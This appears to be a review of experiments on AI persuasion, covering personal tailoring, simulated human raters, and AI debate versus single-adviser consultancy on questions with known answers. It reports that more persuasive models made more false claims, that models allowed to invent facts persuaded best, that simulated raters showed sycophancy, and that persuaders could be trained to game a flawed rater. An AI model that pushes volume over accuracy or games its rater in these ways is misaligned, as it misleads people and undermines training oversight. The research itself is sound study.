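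The AI tailored its replies and also supplied a lot of information, so the overall effect doesn't show how much each contributed. Another version of the experiment could have the AI rebut a different believer's reasons for the same theory. If this worked nearly as well, the information would matter more than the tailoring.

One experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation of their view. This added less than one point to the persuasive effect. But participants could also explain their reasons to the other models during the conversation, so the comparison measures only the value of knowing those reasons at the start, not how much the AI gains by responding to them.

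In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the AI's persuasive effect fell by more than half when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, even though it could still respond to what each person said. This suggests that information explains much of the effect, at least in conversations about candidates.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that tried customized messages and interactive ones on controversial American political issues. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

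### The largest comparison

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, compares tailoring with other ways of making an AI persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant interacted with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its persuasion strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant. The table shows how much each change increased persuasion on a scale of 0 to 100.

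| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
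| Giving the system personal information | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments with personal information about the recipient increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5 percent of the average effect. The best prompt increased the effect more, by 27 percent, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Additional training for persuasion, known as post-training, increased it by up to 51 percent.

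The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. They put the participant's initial view and reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and gave the data to a reward model. The last two methods also used data on age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, how certain the participant was, and how much the issue mattered to them. None of the methods increased persuasion by more than one point.

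The researchers trained a reward model, which is a kind of audience model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a participant's belief would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

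The reward model could therefore predict useful differences between replies, but giving it the participant's age, party or ideology improved its choices very little. It seems to have learned mostly which replies work on people in general, or on anyone who has said the same things so far in the conversation. This fits Coppock's view that different groups respond to the same information in similar ways.

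The test may underestimate what personal information could do, because all the candidate replies at a given turn used the same persuasion strategy. If they also made much the same point, the reward model had little opportunity to pick a different argument for a different person. Personal information might have helped more if the system had chosen between an argument from fairness and one from cost. The experiment also had no mismatched control, so even the 0.43 points might not all come from matching the argument to the person.

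### More claims and more errors

The most effective prompt was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75 percent among models with the developers' own post-training.

These are correlations between conditions, so they don't prove that the extra claims persuaded people. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make the model's arguments more confident in tone or better organized.

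A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
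| Reward model on open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a large open model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time with the prompt about facts, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. Models pushed to make more claims may run out of accurate ones.

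The researchers think the false claims were more likely a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive. The test in which the model was told to use made-up information also supports this, but only weakly, because the instruction barely changed the model's accuracy. In Anthropic's earlier study, models allowed to invent facts were the most persuasive, so the question remains open.

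The researchers also used machine learning to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and personal information. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2. The selected conversations contained about 22 claims each, about 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent. So someone in a selected conversation would have read six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

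### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between Salvi and colleagues and the larger studies comes from their different comparison groups. In a simpler analysis of the same debates, GPT-4 with personal facts moved people 0.36 points further on the five-point scale than human debaters did, equivalent to 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, one of the larger studies, found a difference of only 0.43 points, but it compared AI with and without personal information. The 9 points also include GPT-4's other advantages over people.

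The results are compatible when both comparisons are between versions of an AI. If participants' answers have a standard deviation of 15 to 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points is equivalent to raising the odds by roughly 3 to 5 percent, which is inside the interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent in the *Author Correction*. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, too few to distinguish a negligible benefit from a very large one. Reliably detecting a gain as small as 0.43 points would take tens of thousands of people.

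*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* does not help measure the effect of tailoring, because only one of its 12 comparisons involved a personalized AI. That comparison came from Salvi and colleagues' debates and compared the AI with human opponents.

The choice of topics also affects the results. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only four issues, and the benefit of matching the argument to the recipient ranged from nothing to almost 5 points. They cite an earlier study by Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by demographics and politics worked, but only on some issues. An average over 707 issues is a better guide to tailoring in general, but it could hide a few issues on which tailoring works well, so a campaign focused on one issue would have to test that issue.

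Dialogue is a less convincing explanation. Hackenburg and Margetts thought that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single message, but the large British experiments used conversations and still found only a small benefit. The length of the AI's contribution may matter more. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so tailoring may have helped it choose the right point, which a model that makes 20 claims would probably include anyway.

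The charity posts only partly support the idea that extra claims can substitute for knowing the reader. The posts were short, and people gave slightly more to the matched ones in the second experiment, but people rated GPT-4.5's matched posts no higher than its generic ones. Models have improved since these experiments, so a current model might turn the same profile into a better argument. A researcher could test both possibilities by giving a current model real or mismatched profiles and limiting it to one, five or twenty claims. If extra claims can substitute for knowing the reader, the advantage of the real profile should shrink as the limit rises.

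## Language models as stand-ins for human raters

Comparing how two groups respond to 50 arguments could take close to a million people. A simulated rater is a language model or other program that stands in for a person and reports a belief or verdict. It can read all 50 arguments in minutes. If its answers matched people's, a researcher could try every argument on thousands of simulated nurses, retirees and shop owners, then test on real people only the arguments that seemed to divide the simulated ones.

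### Why researchers simulate raters, and how

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Jared Moore and colleagues paid people $2.50 for a text conversation that typically took about nine minutes. To compare six persuaders, they also ran 7,290 conversations with simulated raters. The same number of conversations with people would have cost about $18,000 in participant payments and taken 1,100 hours. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Paula Rescala and colleagues give another reason for testing models without human participants, which is that experiments on people go out of date whenever a company releases a new model.

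Simulation also avoids exposing people to manipulative text. Researchers can run a simulated rater twice from the same starting belief, once with the argument and once without it, which they can't do with a person. Comparing the two runs directly shows the argument's effect on that individual rater, though only for a simulated one.

Researchers simulate raters in three main ways. With a persona prompt, they tell a language model to be a particular person, such as a 60-year-old nurse who distrusts technology companies, and ask how an argument changes "your" view. With prediction from a profile, they give a model the same description and ask it to predict what that person would think. With an explicit belief model, they store the rater's beliefs as numbers and update them by a fixed rule, as Hadoux and colleagues' chatbot did. This third method may use a language model only to read the arguments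 and write replies.

### Guessing what a stranger thinks

In 2024, Rescala and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and three weaker models, all now long out of date, could predict a person's opinion after a debate from a profile of that person. They used 751 votes on debate.org debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. For each vote, they gave a model the debate and a description of the voter, such as a progressive Christian woman with a graduate degree. The model then predicted whether the voter would agree with the proposition, disagree or be undecided after the debate. Mechanical Turk workers did the same task.

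GPT-4 was right 44.4 percent of the time and the workers 39.9 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. Rescala and colleagues concluded that language models perform on par with humans, but the humans in this comparison were strangers guessing about the voter. One explained a prediction by saying that being a Democrat, white and female all go with supporting gay rights.

Knowing people's opinions also helps more on this task than knowing what persuades them. A voter who supported the death penalty both before and after the debate counts the same as one whom the debate persuaded to support it. GPT-4 predicted voters' initial stances with 42.8 percent accuracy without reading the debate, so reading it seems to have helped very little. Testing only on voters who changed their stance, as Durmus and Cardie did in one of their tasks, would have come closer to measuring persuasion.

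The profiles contained information that the language models did not use. A conventional classifier trained on other voters' profiles correctly predicted a voter's pre-debate stance 55 percent of the time according to the paper's table, or 58 percent according to its text. This classifier, which learned from real voters' answers, did better than GPT-4, which relied on what its training text contained about such people. Adding voters' positions on other political issues to GPT-4's prompt changed its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

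### Predicting who was actually persuaded

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared eight models, most of them much newer, with people who had said whether an argument changed their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but one had earned a delta without any further discussion and the other had earned none. They gave each model a post and one reply at a time, and asked it to judge, in the role of the poster, whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

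Chen and colleagues measured agreement between models and posters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half the replies had earned a delta, so a model that ignored the text would agree with the posters half the time, however often it answered yes. Kappa therefore equals twice the accuracy minus one. The lowest of the eight kappas, 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, corresponds to 54 percent accuracy, and the highest, 0.178 for GPT-5.5, to 59 percent.

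We can roughly convert Rescala and colleagues' results to the same scale. If chance agreement is one third, GPT-4's 44.4 percent accuracy becomes a kappa of 0.17 and the workers' 39.9 percent becomes 0.10. Their study, which put models "on par with humans," therefore reports about the same level of accuracy as the study that found only slight agreement. Rescala and colleagues compare models with people guessing about a voter, while the other study compares them with the person who read the argument and changed their mind. A model can therefore guess as well as the workers and still be a poor substitute for the person whose response it is predicting.

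Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to make the same predictions, so their results don't show how well a person could do on these replies. Some posters may not have read a reply that received no delta, or may have been persuaded by it later in the discussion, and no model could infer this from the text. But the model that reached 70 percent accuracy on an older ChangeMyView collection suggests that the outcomes are more predictable than these eight models' results indicate.

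The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. A researcher who treats agreement among several models as confirmation could therefore be counting the same mistake several times.

### How the question changes the answer

The eight models misjudged 41 to 46 percent of the replies, but they made different kinds of errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 percent, when the true figure was 50 percent. A campaigner's estimate of how often these arguments work would therefore depend heavily on which model they used.

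The wording of the question mattered just as much. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the reply had changed the poster's view, all eight answered yes less often. Gemini answered yes for about 20 percent of the replies instead of 80, and its answers to the two versions of the question matched only 41 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is addressing them. People, by contrast, usually think a message will influence others more than themselves.

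Models and people also responded differently to some features of the text. Both favored longer replies and replies with links, but replies that used many words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people (odds ratio 1.15) and less likely to persuade models (0.91). Assertive words such as "certainly" made replies slightly more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on models. A developer who used these models to select arguments would therefore tend to get replies that reuse more of the original post's words, which people found less convincing.

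### Beliefs after every message

Moore and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed after every message from the persuader, because a before-and-after study can't distinguish someone who climbs steadily from 40 to 55 from someone who jumps from 40 to 70 and then falls to 55. They analyzed 255 conversations between GPT-5 and American participants, one per person. GPT-5's messages were at most 300 characters long or about 30 seconds of speech.

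Some claims were ready-made, such as "Social media are making people stupid", and others concerned decisions in participants' own lives, such as whether to leave a job. GPT-5 changed beliefs about both kinds of claim more than a control conversation about something else did, and it also did so when it spoke aloud. The control group had only nine people, so these comparisons show that GPT-5 had an effect but give only a rough estimate of its size.

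Moore and colleagues then looked for patterns among 84 people who had all discussed the claim about social media, using *k*-means, a method that sorts similar cases into a chosen number of groups. One group of 44 people hardly moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on the 0–100 scale. The other 40 moved sharply at first, then drifted part of the way back, ending an average of 44 points closer.

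The two groups may not be distinct kinds of people. When set to find two groups, *k*-means will produce two even if people range smoothly from stubborn to easily moved, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the total amount of movement largely determined the split. The groups are also based on the responses themselves, so they can't be used to predict a new person's responses.

People who agreed more with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot. But nearly two thirds of the participants started at 65 or above and heard the case against the claim, so the difference may just reflect how much room they had to move.

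### Logic, emotion and credibility

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score each of the persuader's messages from 0 to 2 for logic, emotion and credibility, Aristotle's three means of persuasion. In 32 conversations about ready-made claims, an increase of one standard deviation in appeals to credibility went with about 10 points less movement toward the persuader's side (*p* = 0.048). The same increase in appeals to logic went with 9 points less movement (*p* = 0.11), and for emotion the difference was close to zero.

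Only the credibility result is statistically significant, but it is almost the same size as the logic result, so the 32 conversations can't show that one matters and the other doesn't. Moore and colleagues also analyzed 750 of Salvi and colleagues' debates, where a similar increase in appeals to credibility was associated with about 15 percent lower odds of higher final agreement (*p* = 0.03). Neither logic nor emotion was significantly associated with final agreement in those debates.

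The result for credibility is more believable because it points in the same direction in two data sets, but it doesn't show that appeals to credibility make people less persuaded. Persuaders choose their words in response to the other person. If GPT-5 tends to bring up supposed experience when a conversation is going badly, appeals to credibility will be associated with less persuasion even if they don't reduce it. The same problem affects a result for emotion among the 84 people who discussed social media, where more emotional messages were associated with being in the group that moved a lot (*p* = 0.04).

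The results differ for the ChangeMyView replies. The table shows how often each kind of reply persuaded the posters and, on average, the eight models that took the poster's role.

| Appeals in the reply | Posters persuaded | Models persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 42% | 24% |
| Credibility only | 31% | 30% |
| Credibility and emotion | 43% | 49% |
| Logic, emotion and credibility | 57% | 66% |

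Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. The evidence about emotion comes from only about 60 replies, 25 of which earned a delta, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the posters' rate runs from about 29 to 54 percent, so the models' rate of 24 percent is probably too low. However, most emotional replies also gave reasons, and the models weren't hard to persuade when a reply combined all three appeals.

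The evidence on credibility is less clear. By itself, credibility persuaded models about as rarely as it persuaded people, although only about 13 replies relied on it alone. It carried more weight with the models only when combined with other appeals, and replies that combine appeals may also be more elaborate. A better test would compare replies of similar length with the same reasons and emotional appeals, with and without a claim to expertise.

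The human results on credibility may conflict partly because the two studies define it differently. Chen and colleagues count citing an expert as an appeal to credibility, while Moore and colleagues mostly exclude other people's expertise and look at how speakers present themselves. The speaker may also matter, since a Reddit user can truthfully claim to have lived beside a gas pipeline since childhood, but the same claim from a chatbot is false, and people may notice.

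Researchers also define success differently. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2024) had one model write arguments about climate change for a simulated skeptic, then asked human judges to rate them. The skeptic and the judges both favored arguments that conveyed knowledge, trustworthiness, support or status, and the judges particularly liked knowledge. This suggests that a simulated rater can identify the kinds of argument people consider persuasive, although the ratings don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's beliefs.

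### A rater with explicit beliefs

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated rater that keeps its beliefs in a Bayesian network. This is a set of statements joined by arrows, where each statement's probability depends on the statements pointing to it. In the network for "Students should have to wear school uniforms", two of the supporting beliefs are that uniforms hide differences in family income and that hiding those differences reduces bullying. If an argument makes the rater more confident of a supporting belief, its support for uniforms rises too.

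Gemini 3 Flash wrote four related beliefs for each of 27 claims and drew the arrows. The four beliefs and the claim can each be true or false, which gives 32 combinations. A smaller language model estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult would be to give each combination as survey answers. Moore and colleagues calculated the network's probabilities from these estimates and removed arrows that had little or no consistent effect. Language models supplied both the beliefs and the probability estimates, whereas Hadoux and colleagues had surveyed people to find out what they believed.

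Each time the persuader sends a message, the simulated rater goes through three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five "atoms", each a single claim or appeal. It records which beliefs the atom bears on, whether it helps the persuader, and how far it uses logic, emotion or credibility.
2. The program updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

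The second step uses three numbers. An atom has a strength φ, which depends on the appeals it uses and on how susceptible this rater is to them. It has a relevance *r* to a given belief, from 0 to 1. And it has a direction *p*, where 1 fully supports the persuader's goal, 0 fully opposes it, and 0.5 is neutral. The program calculates

*f* = (φ ÷ 3) × *r* and *u* = 2 × (*p* − 0.5).

The program multiplies the odds of the belief by 1 + *fu* if *u* is positive and divides them by 1 + *f*|*u*| if *u* is negative.

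Suppose the rater assigns a probability of 0.5 to the belief that uniforms hide differences in income. The persuader, who wants more support for uniforms, sends an atom about this belief with φ = 0.9, *r* = 1 and *p* = 0.9. Then *f* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.8, so the odds rise from 1 to 1.24 and the probability rises to 0.55. If the rater's support for uniforms would be 0.66 with the belief and 0.34 without it, overall support rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. The persuader would need many such atoms, or ones aimed directly at the claim, to move this rater far.

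Moore and colleagues made some of these raters susceptible only to logic, some only to emotion and some only to credibility. Nothing in their human data suggests that people divide this way. Under the rule, an appeal to credibility can also have no effect on a rater but can't backfire, so the network can't directly reproduce the negative association with credibility that they found in people.

### Comparing simulated raters with people

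Moore and colleagues compared this rater with two others. The first was a plain language model told to reply as the participant and report how much it agreed. The second added the related beliefs in the network to the same prompt. Movement and error in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is 5 points out of 100.

| Test | People | Bayesian network | Plain model | Model told the related beliefs |
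|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, 0–100 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Error in replaying real conversations | 0.1507 | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | Not tested | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 |
| Movement under repetition minus movement under GPT-5 | Not tested | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 |
| Rank of repetition among six persuaders | Not tested | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

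For the first test, GPT-5.4 read a conversation and the changes in the rater's belief, then scored how human the rater seemed. Moore and colleagues used 50 conversations of each kind, though they say the human ones came from a group for which they list only 32. The network's lead over the plain model may come partly from its writing style. The prompt for its replies included instructions to write short, natural messages and suggested phrases such as "I worry about who gets hurt", while the plain model's prompt contained no advice on style.

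A language model's ratings may also differ from those a person would give. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) compared four models, now outdated, with professional annotators who had read 51 debates. GPT-4o agreed fairly well with the annotators about whether an argument's reasons were relevant and consistent, with a weighted kappa of up to 0.6. But it called only 2 percent of the debates a draw, compared with 24 percent for the annotators. The annotators agreed with each other about who won with a kappa of just 0.41, which limits how well any judge could match them. The paper describes the models' agreement with people as near chance overall, which understates their agreement on the simpler questions.

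In the replay test, Moore and colleagues started each simulated rater from the beliefs of one of the 84 people who had discussed social media, then compared the rater's final beliefs with that person's. The test therefore doesn't depend on a model's opinion of what seems human. The network beat the plain model by 0.0025, or a quarter of a point out of 100, and they call the result only a pilot signal.

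All three simulated raters had smaller errors than the human benchmark, which came from comparing people who had started with similar beliefs. A simulated rater can do this without responding like a real person. Real people vary around their group's average, so a rater that always gives that average can have a smaller error than another real person would. It would be useful to add to the test a rater that reports the average belief change of everyone who started with the same beliefs. If it did as well as the network, the network's beliefs and arrows would not improve the prediction.

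The repetition test used a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The network moved 6.9 points less with this persuader than with GPT-5, while the plain model moved 7.6 points more. On the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet, the plain model stayed near 3 points with GPT-5 but went to 92 with the repeated sentence alone.

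The plain model ranked repetition second among six persuaders, ahead of four recent language models, so a company that trained a persuader to score well with this model could end up with one that repeats itself. The network ranked repetition last, as most people would expect, but this follows almost directly from its design, because an atom has little strength unless it uses logic, emotion or credibility. Moore and colleagues tested none of the six persuaders on people, so the −6.9 could also be too low. The network also rated Gemini 3.1 Pro much lower than the other simulated raters did. The results show that the ranking depends on the choice of rater, but they don't show which ranking is right.

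### Group differences or stereotypes?

Most of the evidence that persona prompts can represent real groups concerns opinions. Chen and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. In one, by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, a language model reproduced how demographic groups answer surveys. In the other, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found substantial mismatches for particular groups and topics. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of simulated political debates by Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which models' biases overrode their assigned viewpoints.

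A model can predict a group's opinions correctly and still be wrong about what persuades the group. If Coppock is right, a good argument for a policy moves Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts. A model that is prompted to answer as a Republican, and rejects the argument because Republicans oppose the policy, would match Republicans' initial opinion but miss how much the argument changes it. Rescala and colleagues' test wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it scores the model on the voter's final stance.

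Stereotypes also exaggerate differences. Suppose an argument persuades 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men, but a simulation predicts that it will persuade every woman and no men. The simulation gets the direction of the difference right, but predicts a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 10. It would also be right about 55 percent of individuals, which is better than GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChangeMyView replies.

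*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) gives some reason to suspect that personas exaggerate the benefit of matching the persuader to the audience. In its simulations, one language model with a persona tried to persuade another, and with nearly all the models, persuasion increased as the two personas became more alike. But when Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues ran an experiment with real Americans, messages in the voice of the reader's own party had no significant overall advantage. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because the simulations used a statistical measure of how far two distributions of answers differ, which by itself doesn't show the direction of the change. Still, a campaigner who relied on such simulations might spend money on matching that does little to persuade voters.

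A model's bias toward one side of an issue can also look like a difference between groups. Moore and colleagues tested the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, using the model that had been told the related beliefs. The model's agreement rose from 1 to 93 when GPT-5 argued for the claim, but stayed at 99 when GPT-5 argued against it. If a study's simulated conservatives started near 1 and its simulated liberals near 99, the researcher would conclude that conservatives are far easier to persuade, even though the same model would move toward the claim but not away from it whichever group it was simulating.

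None of these studies tests whether a persona prompt reproduces the difference in belief change between two real groups. Chen and colleagues gave their models no information about the poster beyond the post, and Moore and colleagues didn't match their raters' susceptibilities to those of real people. Someone with access to the data behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could test this, since the data include the age, party and belief change of tens of thousands of participants.

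### Checks before a simulated rater replaces people

A simulated rater should predict how much people's beliefs change when neither their answers nor the arguments they read were used to build it. Its errors should be smaller than those of simple guesses, such as that no one's belief changes or that everyone's changes by the average amount. It should also reproduce how much people's responses vary, because a rater that always gives the average answer can have small errors but can't show how audiences differ.

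A stand-in model's answers shouldn't depend much on irrelevant details. To check this, researchers can ask the same question in the first and third person, give the same profile to a different model, and repeat every run. MiniMax-M2.5, one of Chen and colleagues' eight models, gave the same answer in all three runs for only 58.5 percent of the replies. Researchers can also test the model with repeated sentences and irrelevant texts, provided that they show them to people too, because the model's answers should shift as much as people's do, not simply resist persuasion.

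Researchers can test whether a profile improves a model's predictions by swapping it for someone else's, just as tailoring experiments give some participants an argument meant for another person. If the profile helps, the swap should make the predictions worse. Predictions made with the correct profiles should also match both the direction and the size of the differences between real groups. Measuring these differences takes so many people that researchers would probably have to pool many arguments and check whether those with the largest simulated differences also have the largest real ones.

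The most demanding test of a simulated rater is to have it choose arguments and then measure how well they persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a version of this test, in which replies selected by a reward model made open models more persuasive to real participants. Personal details hardly improved the reward model's choices, so the result supports using it as a model of people in general but not of how audiences differ. Even a rater that passes needs retesting once developers start training models to score well with it, because the training will favor any arguments the rater overrates.

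## Raters judging AI arguments when the right answer is known

When a question has a known answer, such as whether surgical masks block aerosols better than homemade cloth ones, researchers can see which raters an AI's argument moves toward that answer and which it moves away from it. They can't do this for a question like whether schools should require uniforms, which has no answer to look up. Developers who train models on human approval need this information, because when raters approve convincing wrong answers, the model learns to produce more of them.

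### One adviser or two debaters

In consultancy, researchers assign an AI adviser an answer to argue for, which usually has a 50 percent chance of being right. The rater can question the adviser before deciding. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the rater judges which is right.

Supporters of debate hope that it is easier to expose a falsehood than to keep defending one. Debate also guarantees that someone argues for the right answer, which nobody does in half of all consultancies. A rater who knows nothing about the subject will be right half the time in a consultancy, whether they always trust the adviser or never do. But in earlier debate experiments cited by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

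In 2024 researchers disagreed about how much being right would help a persuader. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, suggests that persuasive models might find the best case for surprising but sound positions, or might argue persuasively for anything. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging results for debate, with non-expert judges reaching up to 88 percent accuracy on difficult reading-comprehension questions. In consultancy, however, the truth had a smaller advantage when the models were more persuasive.

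### Mainstream and skeptical judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had strong beliefs about the subject. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o, now outdated, argued over three rounds and could cite both reliable websites and misinformation. The judges couldn't see the sources, so they had to rely on its arguments.

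The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after.

| Set-up | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 63.4 → 55.9 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Debate | 64.2 → 71.1 | 62.0 → 69.0 |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. They report that debate helped mainstream judges most because they compare it with consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among skeptics, because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate.

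The paper's detailed results show why. This table combines them according to whether the adviser was arguing for the right answer.

| Adviser argued for | Mainstream judges correct | Skeptical judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 63% → 86% | 61% → 82% |
| The wrong answer | 64% → 29% | 58% → 47% |

Both groups usually accepted the right answer when the adviser argued for it. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, 71 percent of mainstream judgments ended up wrong, compared with 53 percent of skeptical ones. People who trust health authorities may be more inclined to trust an adviser who cites sources, but the study didn't test this. Judges switched to the adviser's answer in about 60 percent of the sessions where it disagreed with them, so many of their errors came from giving in too easily, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement in consultancy often triggered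 resistance.

The difference between the groups is still uncertain. Each judge assessed several claims, so the 448 consultancies provide less information than 448 consultancies with different judges would. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, they found no significant evidence that the benefit of debate depended on the judge's beliefs (*p* = 0.13).

Which group judges more accurately also depends on how often the adviser is right. If both groups responded to each argument as they did here, but the adviser were right 90 percent of the time, mainstream judges would be about 80 percent accurate and skeptics 78 percent. They would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 81 percent of the time. Below that rate, such as when half the advice is wrong, skeptics would be more accurate because of their caution.

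Another weakness in the study's comparison of debate with consultancy is that Rahman and colleagues didn't assign judges to the two set-ups at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Part of debate's 10-point overall advantage could therefore come from better or more practiced judges. This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since AI judges, which weren't selected this way, also did better with debate.

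Debate also gave people a better sense of how likely they were to be right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by always reporting 50 percent confidence.

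### AI judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each human judge, using a profile of that person's demographics and answers to questions about COVID-19. In debates, these AI judges were right 77.3 percent of the time, or 78.5 percent when the debaters could also read the judge's profile. The human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time, and GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8 percent of the time.

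The profiles made GPT-4o more accurate, but they didn't make it judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It reached the same verdict as the human judge on 66.1 percent of debates with a profile and 67.9 percent without one. An AI that is right 78 percent of the time and a person who is right 70 percent of the time would agree on about 61 percent of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancies, however, the profiles raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent. Developers might prefer AI judges with profiles for getting correct verdicts, but would learn little from them about which debates would mislead skeptics.

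### Confidence, expertise and effort

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* looks for differences between raters that are more general than their beliefs about COVID-19, using 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. One asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half as big as it is on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. People answered the questions, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer.

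The researchers combined 677 conversations from four experiments in which an AI disagreed with the person's first answer. The table shows their statistical model's predictions of how often the AI would change the person's answer.

| First answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the AI argued for the wrong one | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the right one | 83% | 77% |

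People who weren't sure of their answer followed the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Confident people resisted the AI mainly when their own answer was right, perhaps because they knew something that helped them spot a bad argument. Correct answers had no such advantage when the adviser stated an answer without giving reasons, which suggests that people needed to hear the argument to notice that something was wrong with it. The AI sometimes abandoned a wrong answer it had to defend. It did so in 54 percent of the conversations where it had to argue that the answer to the sourdough question was day 5.

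People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate at the start but no harder to persuade. Only 3 percent of the self-ratings were "advanced", though, so we can infer little from this about how a professional physicist would respond.

People with a greater need for cognition, or taste for effortful thinking, were harder to persuade. A one-standard-deviation increase in this trait lowered the AI's success rate by 3.9 percentage points. Of the ten parts of the persuasion scale, only this one still predicted changes in confidence after correction for multiple tests. Its effect on changes of answer narrowly missed significance. The analysis controlled for whether the AI was right, but it doesn't show that these people resisted wrong answers more than right ones, so their resistance may not have made them more accurate.

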